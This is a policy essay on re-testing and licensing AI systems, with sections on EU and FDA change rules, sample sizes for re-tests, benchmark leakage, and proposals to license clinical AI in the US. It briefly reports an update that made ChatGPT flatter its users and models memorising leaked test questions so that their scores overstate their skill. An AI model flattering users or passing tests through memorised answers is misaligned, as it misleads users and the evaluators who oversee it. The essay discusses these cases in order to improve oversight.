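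This test is partly circular, because a provider often can't know whether an update has affected accuracy or robustness, two of the things the Act regulates, until it has re-tested the system. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, is broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. That wording would work better as a trigger because a provider could apply it before testing, but a recital only guides interpretation of the binding text.

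*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses borderline cases involving a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system every year on recent applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version that changes the system's accuracy significantly. Whether each change requires a new assessment depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment, so that fewer of them require a new one.

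Another of Schnurr's cases shows how a rule that covers one system at a time can miss the effects of a change. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to help advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and they become more accurate for elderly people. But a "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients, so the third system may start missing people who are deteriorating, even though nobody has changed it. To catch this, the hospital would have to re-test the whole chain whenever any system in it changed.

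The EU has a separate rule for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). With 200 billion parameters and 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that comes to

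6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸

or about a millionth of the threshold. Fine-tuning on that scale was enough to change GPT-4o's conduct, so the threshold is no use as a re-test trigger. Its purpose is to decide who has a provider's legal duties, and for that a high threshold is more defensible, since it spares small companies the paperwork of a model developer.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them but didn't change the definition of substantial modification. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that providers are meant to follow. In June, Schnurr was still urging the Commission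 to include examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial in its forthcoming guidelines.

The Omnibus makes re-testing easier for a hospital that modifies someone else's system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when a modification makes the hospital the new provider, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

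### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. For many devices, the manufacturer must make a new submission before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". A company that retrained its software every month could spend much of its time waiting for FDA review.

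In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change that fails the plan's tests or is outside its description falls under the ordinary rule.

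Suppose the refill assistant had such a plan. The company might promise to retrain it each quarter on corrected refill decisions, and to release the new version only if it wrongly approved no more requests than the old one on a sealed set of cases. The FDA would have reviewed the test before anyone knew the result, which would make it harder for the company to choose a test that its update happens to pass.

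Approving a change in advance works best when the manufacturer can already describe it. Retraining on more data of the same kind is easy to describe. Replacing the language model with one that its developer hasn't yet built is much harder to describe, because tests written for the old model may miss the new one's weaknesses. An authority could reasonably approve the first kind of change ahead of time and require a full exam for the second.

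### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the largest models have their own rules about when to repeat tests for dangerous abilities. Early versions relied on "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI's first framework (2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

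OpenAI's April 2025 version bases re-testing on events instead of multiples of effective compute. It covers new frontier models, and also significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if those changes make earlier test reports inadequate. This suits a competence licence better. The older triggers were designed to detect models becoming more dangerous, but re-testing for a competence licence also has to detect them becoming worse, which can happen with little additional computing. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would almost certainly have fallen far short of a doubling in effective compute, and compressing a model uses very little computing.

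Triggers that depend on judgement can lead to disputes about whether they have been met. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026. The company meets it when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold concerns danger, not re-testing, but a licence that required a new exam after any "significant" change would lead to similar disputes. An authority could avoid much of this by requiring licence holders to report every change of model, prompt or tools, and deciding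 itself which changes need an exam.

### Signals from daily use

Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody reported, including those the company doesn't know about. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose building monitoring into the machine. A robot would hold descriptions of how its parts should behave and of the limits within which the regulator certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can treat this as a fault, tell its operator and stop relying on that sensor. This lets the robot detect that it may be leaving the conditions its certificate covers, though it can't renew the certificate itself.

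A language model has no comparable description of its parts to check, so its behavior has to be monitored from outside. Suppose the refill assistant normally refers 5% of requests to a pharmacist, and the rate rises to 6%. An 80% chance of detecting the rise would require about 8,200 requests from before the change and as many after it, and a large pharmacy network handles that many in a day. Nobody has to grade the answers, because the software already records each referral.

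However, referrals could rise because the assistant has become more cautious or because flu season has begun. The rate could also stay at 5% while the assistant refers the wrong patients. A monitoring signal is therefore a good reason to re-test early, but it is a poor substitute for the re-test itself. Having pharmacists grade a small daily sample of replies would reveal some problems that don't show up in the referral rate.

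### How many questions a re-test needs

Suppose the assistant's true accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. That is 300 extra mistakes in every 10,000 requests, which most pharmacies would want to know about. The authority gives the assistant a fresh set of questions as long as the original exam and compares the two scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new accuracy, the number of independent questions needed at each sitting is about

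n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. With these figures,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.113) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The whole US medical licensing exam has only about a thousand multiple-choice questions. With 200 questions at each sitting, the authority would have about a 15% chance of detecting the fall.

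A rule that lets a system keep its licence unless the re-test shows a significant decline favours short exams, because a short exam rarely detects a decline. The authority could reverse the burden of proof and require the company to show, with the usual 95% confidence interval, that accuracy has not fallen by three points or more. If the system's accuracy was still 90%, the company would need about 1,570 questions per sitting for an 80% chance of meeting this requirement, so it would have reason to request a longer exam.

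Using the same questions both times makes the comparison more efficient. Most questions will have the same result at both sittings, and the authority can concentrate on those that changed. If a is the share that went from right to wrong and b the share that went from wrong to right, the number of questions needed is about

n ≈ 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

For a fall of three points, a − b is 0.03, and the answer depends on how many results changed in all:

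| Results that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0% | 260 |
| 7% | 5% | 2% | 610 |
| 12% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 1,050 |
| 20.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 1,780 |

In the last row, the results at the two sittings are unrelated, so re-using the questions doesn't help. The third row is close to the change between GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions on medical exam questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the chance changes, so fewer questions are needed.

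All these figures assume that the questions are independent. If the exam has five questions about each drug, a system that misunderstands one drug may miss all five. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions on the same drug, 1,770 questions give only as much information as about 980 independent ones.

The overall score also doesn't show where a fall happened. A three-point drop could mean slightly worse answers everywhere, or it could mean that accuracy on questions about pregnant patients, which make up 5% of the exam, fell from 90% to 30%. About seven questions in that category at each sitting would be enough to detect a fall that large. But an authority that checks 20 categories separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Lowering the rate to 0.25% for each category brings the overall chance back to about 5%, and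 roughly 13 questions at each sitting would still be enough to detect the fall in the pregnancy category. A re-test of a few hundred questions, spread deliberately across categories, can therefore detect a severe fall in a single category.

### Old questions and leaks

Re-using questions saves money only if the system hasn't learned the answers. Suppose that a share c of the old questions has leaked into a model's training data, and it now gets all of those right. If its true accuracy is p, its score will be

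score = p + c × (1 − p)

A system whose true accuracy had fallen to 87% would still score 90% if 23% of the questions had leaked, so the authority would conclude that nothing had changed.

Leaks of this kind have happened. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI, an AI data company, wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were better at reproducing the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of a drop. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory.

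Those questions were public, whereas licensing bodies keep theirs secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain when the candidate is a hosted model, because the authority has to send every question to the developer's computers, and the developer may have a copy after the first sitting. A contract could forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but the authority would have trouble checking. The questions can stay on the authority's own machines if the developer lets it run the model there or has published the parameters.

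Exam questions also leak among human candidates. In January 2024, the US medical licensing programme invalidated the scores of a group of candidates associated with Nepal after finding signs that they had seen questions in advance. Leaked questions help only the people who study them, but if they enter a model's training data, they help every copy of that model.

### Question banks and equating

Exam boards protect themselves by keeping a large bank of secret questions and drawing a different selection for each exam. They try out new questions on candidates before scoring them, and they retire questions that too many people have seen. An authority that used 1,770 new questions every month would need about 21,000 a year. Few boards could afford to write that many for one occupation, but one bank could serve every company seeking a licence for refill assistants.

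Fresh questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, and a paper that happened to be three points easier would hide a three-point decline. Boards correct for this by equating, a statistical adjustment that puts scores from different papers on one scale. A common approach starts from a model of how a candidate with ability θ does on a question of difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

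When a candidate's ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (b), the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Boards usually include some old questions, called anchors, in the new exam. If candidates do as well as before on the anchors but worse on the new questions, the board concludes that the new questions are harder and adjusts the scores upwards.

If the anchor questions leaked, this method would mislead the authority. An assistant that had memorised them might score 95% on the anchors and 87% on the new questions. Equating would attribute the gap to harder new questions and raise the assistant's score, even though the assistant had got worse.

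With software, the authority can also equate papers by giving both to a dozen openly published models, using saved copies that never change. An exam board can't do this with people, because their knowledge changes over the years. Suppose the models average 84% on the old paper and 81% on the new one. They can't have declined or learned the questions, so the new paper must be harder for them. If we treat the questions in each paper as equally difficult, the formula above implies that an assistant that scored 87% on the new paper would have scored about 89% on the old one. Most of its apparent fall from 90% therefore came from the change of paper.

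The reference models have to resemble the system under test, because what is hard for one kind of candidate may be easy for another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied a similar statistical model to 26 AI systems and 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but the difficulty for AI barely rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If an authority matched two exam papers by how hard pharmacists found them, the papers could still differ in difficulty for an AI assistant.

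For a planned update, the authority can avoid most of this by giving the old and new versions the same questions, which neither has seen before, on the same day. It can then compare answers efficiently, question by question, and any difference in difficulty affects both versions. The developer must keep the old version running until the exam is over, which would be a reasonable licence condition. If the system changed without anyone noticing, there may be no old version left to test, and the authority must rely on stored answers to old questions.

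### When nearly every system passes

An exam is saturated when nearly every candidate scores close to full marks. Leading models already score that high on Japan's medical licensing exam and the US law school admission test. METR has the same problem with its tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so it has to build longer ones as models improve.

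Saturation is less of a problem for licensing than for a league table, because a licensing exam can still do its job when every system meets the minimum standard. A saturated exam is also better at detecting some declines, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Detecting a fall from 98% to 95% takes about 590 questions per sitting, a third of the number needed for a fall from 90% to 87%.

But a saturated exam can't detect a loss of skill on cases harder than the ones it contains. A new version of the assistant could be much worse than the last one at managing patients with kidney failure who take nine drugs, and still score 98% on an exam of routine refills. That would matter if the pharmacy had begun sending it such patients because the previous version handled them well. The authority should keep the old questions as a check on basic skills and add harder ones before it allows the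 assistant to do harder work.

Hard questions are expensive to write and grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A refill question is much easier to write than an evaluation of AI research, so models may well be able to draft some of the exam. Experts would still have to choose and check the difficult cases. Pharmacies could supply some of these from refill requests that a pharmacist had to correct. Where pharmacists disagree about the right answer, the authority would need several of them to grade each reply.

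## Scope, supervision and revocation in proposals to license clinical AI

A re-test protects patients only if someone can act on a bad result. Premise 5 requires an authority that can limit, supervise and withdraw a licence, and a person or company that is accountable for what the system does. The most concrete plans for this are in medicine. Since late 2025, two groups of researchers, a policy institute, the main American doctors' association and the state of Utah have each set out terms on which AI could treat patients.

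Proposals to license clinical AI disagree about what should hold the licence. A regulator could license the AI system, much as a state licenses a doctor, or the company that runs it. A third option is to authorise a single clinical function, such as renewing blood pressure prescriptions, without recognising a new kind of practitioner. When something goes wrong, this choice affects who is punished and how much care has to stop.

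### Licensing the system like a new doctor

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors proposed licensing clinical AI systems. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, they argue that the FDA's rules for medical software suit a tool from one manufacturer that does one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions, but a generative AI product does many. They also argue that nobody is clearly accountable for the result, because one company may build the model, another may fine-tune it and others may add plug-ins.

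Under the proposal, an AI system would first pass "AI national board examinations" in a set of defined competencies. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot at a nationally accredited health system. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently, and would include guidance on how closely a clinician must supervise each function.

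Each hospital's AI committee would then choose which of the licensed functions to allow on its own wards, as hospitals already decide which procedures each surgeon may perform. The committee could switch off a system that missed local quality thresholds. This is useful because a hospital could act on its own bad results without waiting for a national decision.

A licensed system would be retested every year on updated benchmarks, and a licensing board would review reports of the system's clinical performance. The board would also need to be told about every update to the system between tests. It could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models.

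Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed this approach in *JAMA* in April 2026, with stricter entry requirements for systems that act without supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that such a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover a defined scope in one setting and last one or two years.

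Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI there might take histories and recommend next steps, but only a clinician could prescribe. The AI would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

The median is a higher standard than the pass mark, but leading models already outscore most human candidates on these exams, so few serious applicants would fail. Bressman (2026) now writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants tests for the faults these systems are prone to, including invented facts, flattery and erratic answers. Without such tests, nearly all the evidence in the Bergman plan would have to come from the supervised period.

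### What a supervised period can show

Suppose the licensing board requires 1,000 reviewed cases with no serious error. As with the driving tests, n clean cases put an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate p, but only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice a fraction d of serious errors, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If reviewers notice every serious error, finding none in 1,000 cases rules out serious error rates above about 0.3%. If they notice only 60% of serious errors, the bound rises to 0.5%, which would allow up to 100 serious errors a year in a clinic with 20,000 visits.

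Doctors who see the AI's plan first may find it easy to agree with. The board could measure this by having them decide a sample of cases before they see the plan. This takes more of their time, but their agreement is better evidence when they reach it independently.

Choosing where to hold the residency is a harder problem, because the clinics that would gain most from a licensed AI have the fewest doctors to supervise it. Bressman and his co-authors would use a limited number of well-equipped health systems, whose patients may differ from those of a rural clinic. Bergman himself warns about this, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis, to show that good results reported by a vendor don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

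Repeating the full residency at each of 500 clinics, with 1,000 cases reviewed at five minutes each, would take nearly 42,000 hours, or about 21 years of one doctor's working time. A full residency at a few centres, followed by 100 reviewed cases at each clinic, would cut the local work to about two years. But 100 cases without an error rule out only error rates above 3%, so the local check would find a system that did badly with local patients but miss one that did slightly worse than at the centres.

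Bergman argues for eventually reducing supervision because AI that assists doctors can stretch the existing workforce only so far and may worsen burnout. Systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision could add capacity. Most of the benefit he expects therefore comes after the reviewers have left, when the evidence from the supervised period has to be sufficient without them.

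Both teams want a federal body to set the standards. Bergman and his co-authors ask Congress for an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The office's certification would bind the states, which would keep control of scope, supervision and enforcement. Bressman's team would prefer a federal digital licensing board, but suggests that the FDA could assess systems before release while state medical boards handled discipline. Different states could then reach different decisions about the same software on the same evidence, so the coordinating body the team proposes would need the power to settle these disputes.

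### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill to license companies that provide AI clinical services. *The AI Clinical Services Act* argues that patients already wait months for specialists and use consumer health apps with no oversight. A licensed company would carry malpractice insurance, so an injured patient would have someone to claim against.

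The latest version, 2.1, dates from 25 September. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article on the physician Azra Bihorac's blog. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that circulates model bills to state legislators, uses much the same text.

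The full August version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), requires a licence for any AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human involved in each case, but not for AI that only provides information. The company must name an official to receive legal notices and a doctor as medical director. It must also carry insurance and post a bond of at least $50,000.

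The first licence is provisional and normally lasts two years. During that time the state may limit how many patients the AI treats, where it treats them and for which conditions, and may require doctors to confirm a set number of its decisions. To get a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. This is a sensible order for collecting evidence, but other parts of the bill weaken it.

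The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the ethics review takes longer. If the state misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. This licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. During that time, the company's sworn statement may be the only evidence of competence that the state has accepted.

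The deadline is useful because an understaffed or hostile agency could otherwise block a good system by never deciding. But if the agency misses the deadline, the state could refund the fee or let the company challenge the delay in court. Either would put pressure on the agency without exposing patients to an unexamined system.

The limits on early use also have a large exception. A provisional licensee may treat any consenting patient, despite caps on numbers or locations, if a doctor attests that the patient has a high need. The grounds include living in an area short of clinicians, having several chronic conditions, and being terminally ill. These patients have the most to gain from extra care, but many are also the frailest, and the exception lifts caps that were meant to contain early mistakes.

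A general rule that restricts AI providers would need six votes from a nine-member board appointed by the governor, so any four members could block it. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. No other licensing board could restrict doctors' use of a licensed service. But the official in charge could suspend or revoke an individual company's licence without a board vote, so the state would find it easier to punish one company than to limit a practice that every company shares.

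Auditors would rely on version logs to replay a patient's case. The bill requires a company to keep a snapshot of each version, including its parameters and prompts, for two years. However, it exempts any part the company can't access, such as a third-party language model, so a company that rents its model wouldn't have to keep a snapshot of the part that interpreted the patient's symptoms.

### Authorising one function

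The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for clinical AI agents on 13 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework uses four questions to determine what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. The framework uses the word "licensure", which a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. Separate AMA policy rules out licensing AI as a physician.

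A narrow authorisation is easier to test and to withdraw. An authority that found a fault in how a system adjusted insulin could stop that function without stopping its acne advice. But patients don't keep to one function. The FDA noted in a 2026 discussion paper that a medical device may start a conversation by informing the patient and later direct them. An authority that approved a system only for prescription refills would still have to test whether it recognised an emergency during a refill request.

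The AMA's approach is closer to Bressman's than their wording suggests, since his licence would also list functions. The proposals differ more over the AI's status. The AMA framework creates no new practitioner, whereas the Cicero bill recognises a legal relationship between the patient and the AI provider, lets the company bill for care, and stops insurers refusing a covered service just because AI delivered it.

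The AMA followed with a paper on liability on 29 October, covered in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA would assign responsibility based on each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

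Bressman's team instead proposed holding supervising clinicians and their institutions liable under a restricted licence or for higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as systems gained independence, for instance on lower-risk tasks. This gives supervisors a reason to be attentive, but it also reduces the developer's liability where mistakes do the most damage, and a supervising doctor can't inspect how the developer trained the model.

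Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for these devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Doctors and hospitals would benefit from this, but the argument still holds for faults in the model. A hospital is better placed, however, to notice that a system does badly with its own patients.

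### Utah's pilots

In January 2026, before anyone had settled these questions, Utah let a company called Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions through an AI chatbot. The state used a "regulatory sandbox", which allows officials to waive laws for promising technology. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

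In the first phase, human doctors reviewed every order. By July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

The head of the state's medical licensing board says its members learned of the launch from the news. In March, 11 members wrote to the state asking it to halt the programme, because automatic renewals could keep patients on drugs with dangerous side effects or interactions. The board's members had the most experience of disciplining prescribers but no power to stop the programme, which was still running in July.

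Bressman criticizes the evidence, describing an approach in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance after launch. Reviewing every order is a safeguard while it lasts, and it could also produce good evidence for the next phase. Whether it does depends on who sets the error rate at which review may end, and whether they set it before seeing the results.

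Federal authority over the pilot was also unclear. Bressman argues that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Utah and the company reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with state approval, but it had not left committee by April.

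In October, Utah announced more pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names projects by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the work ranges from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. Outside evaluation partly addresses Bressman's concern if the evaluators choose the measures and can publish bad results.

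### What counts as supervision

On 24 November, Utah's AI policy office posted a draft law for the 2027 session, which it says is "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of system:

| Class | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, and a clinician decides before anything happens |
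| Directive | Acts before a clinician reviews the action, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary sandbox agreement, with regular audits. Nonalgorithmic's account lists agreements, protocols, audits and liability as safeguards, but does not include a competence exam.

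The draft is most useful on supervision. Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. This rules out checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming that a form is complete, and letting output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. It also rules out review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

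These exclusions would prevent a company from describing a nearly automatic system as supervised. A doctor who reviews 200 refill orders in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough for a stable patient on one drug but is unlikely to be for a patient on nine. Doctronic's co-founder imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they do today, which would be hard to combine with this kind of review.

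Supervising doctors also have to think about their own liability. In a Brown University study described by Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient who sued. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the figure fell to 48.8%.

Utah's draft would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. This seems fair to a doctor whom the system misled. But jurors are also harsh towards doctors who miss something an AI flagged, and together these could make agreeing with the AI the safest choice for a doctor who doubts it. Telling jurors how often the system is wrong would reduce that pressure, and a licensing authority could require developers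 to publish error rates.

For systems that act before review, the draft would hold whoever controls the system liable for malpractice, as if they were a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable it. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability. Hospitals would also have to record which version of each tool they run and who can overrule it, and the state would enforce this through the hospital's own licence.

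### A product sold for profit

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison between AI agents and clinicians. In a September 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, he calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he reasons that an agent can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician can, and that its maker has a reason to exaggerate what it does. He therefore argues that regulators should check the maker's claims independently and control the conditions of use.

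He gives the example of an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication. The same software may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it and riskier when anyone can use it without a doctor. Similarly, a counselling agent may help someone who uses it in moderation and harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day.

Defenders of licensing can accept nearly all of this. A scope of practice is a set of conditions of use, and Bressman's team would keep the FDA's assessment before release. They question what product regulation has achieved. As of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model, so companies were either staying outside its definition of a device or going to states like Utah. Sharfstein's point about scale is harder to answer, and is a reason for a licensing authority to require more evidence for an AI system than for one doctor.

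The FDA may be moving towards a licensing approach. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If it has that authority, an FDA competency test could provide the national standard that both research teams want without creating a new kind of practitioner.

California legislators took a different approach in SB 903, a mental health care bill they sent to the governor in September. The bill lets an AI score a standard questionnaire but requires a licensed professional to interpret the score, so it relies on a licence that already exists. The industry group TechNet objected that an earlier version would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when mental health workers are scarce. The bottleneck is a drawback, but a clinician can notice when a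 patient has been talking to a chatbot all day.

Medical boards and patient groups worry most about accountability. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that injured patients may struggle to find out who was responsible, partly because some vendors have contracts that protect the vendors and patients have trouble getting the records. Public Citizen also objects that the term "AI doctor" suggests a licence and professional duties that no software has. Licensing AI could add to this confusion if patients thought the licence meant the same as a doctor's. The Cicero bill would require patients to acknowledge that an autonomous provider is an AI without routine human oversight, which would help with the confusion but not with access to records.

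The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has moved from advising doctors to addressing AI systems themselves. FSMB (2024) stressed the accountability of clinicians who use AI. In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to draft guidance on AI tools and state sandboxes (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Landi's *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026) reports that in December the federation called for doctor-level standards and tighter oversight of autonomous clinical AI. Each state board must decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

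Cicero suspects that doctors' groups want to protect their incomes, and under its bill, regulation must not serve that purpose. Bihorac replies that the bill's damages cap and insurance rules serve AI companies' interests just as clearly. Both are probably right, which is a good reason to have people paid by neither side choose the tests and thresholds.

### What revocation would stop

When a state revokes a doctor's licence, one person stops practising. The effect of revoking an AI licence depends on who or what holds it:

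| Licence holder | What has to stop | How the fault could continue |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Every copy of the system | The developer releases a similar model under a new name |
| Company | All its licensed services, including sound ones | Another company uses the same underlying model |
| Clinical function | One task | The same fault affects a function that is still authorised |

If one licence covers every copy of a system, suspending it stops them all, so the authority has to weigh the harm from a fault against the harm from stopping. Suppose a refill assistant handles 200,000 requests a day and a new fault seriously harms one patient in 50,000, or four a day. Suspending the assistant would leave some patients without their medicine, and one in 1,000 of them might come to serious harm. If good backup limits the share who go without to 1%, suspension harms two patients a day, and the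 authority should suspend the assistant. If 5% go without, suspension harms ten a day, which is more than the fault does.

The break-even point is 2%, so the authority has to secure enough backup before it grants the licence. The Cicero bill requires a wind-down plan. Its detailed terms give the company 72 hours to transfer patient records and cover funding for the transfer and later claims, but they don't require anyone to be available to see the patients.

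Steps short of revocation will often be better. An authority could suspend a single function, suspend use for one group of patients, or return all users to an earlier tested version. Bressman's scheme allows for probation and compulsory patches, and each local committee could switch off its own copy of the system.

Quickly replacing a suspended model is good for patients if the successor corrects the fault, but it is a problem if the developer changes only the name. If the disciplinary record belonged only to the model, the renamed version would start with a clean record, which a suspended doctor can't do. A public database of disciplined models should therefore also name the company and the underlying model. The authority could then require any successor, and any other product built on the same underlying model, to pass a test for the known fault before it treats patients.

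When a company holds the licence, a new version of its AI system normally runs under the existing licence. The Cicero bill requires annual performance reports but no new exam when the model changes. Owners whose company loses its licence could also start another company. The bill provides for criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of the company, but having run a company that lost its licence is not a crime, so applicants should have to disclose it.

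Sanctions also affect firms differently from people, because a company compares costs. If skipping a test saves $2 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine must exceed $20 million before the test is worth running on financial grounds alone. The Cicero bill leaves the amount of its daily fine for each state to set. Suspension is a stronger threat because it stops revenue immediately, if the authority has enough backup to carry it out.

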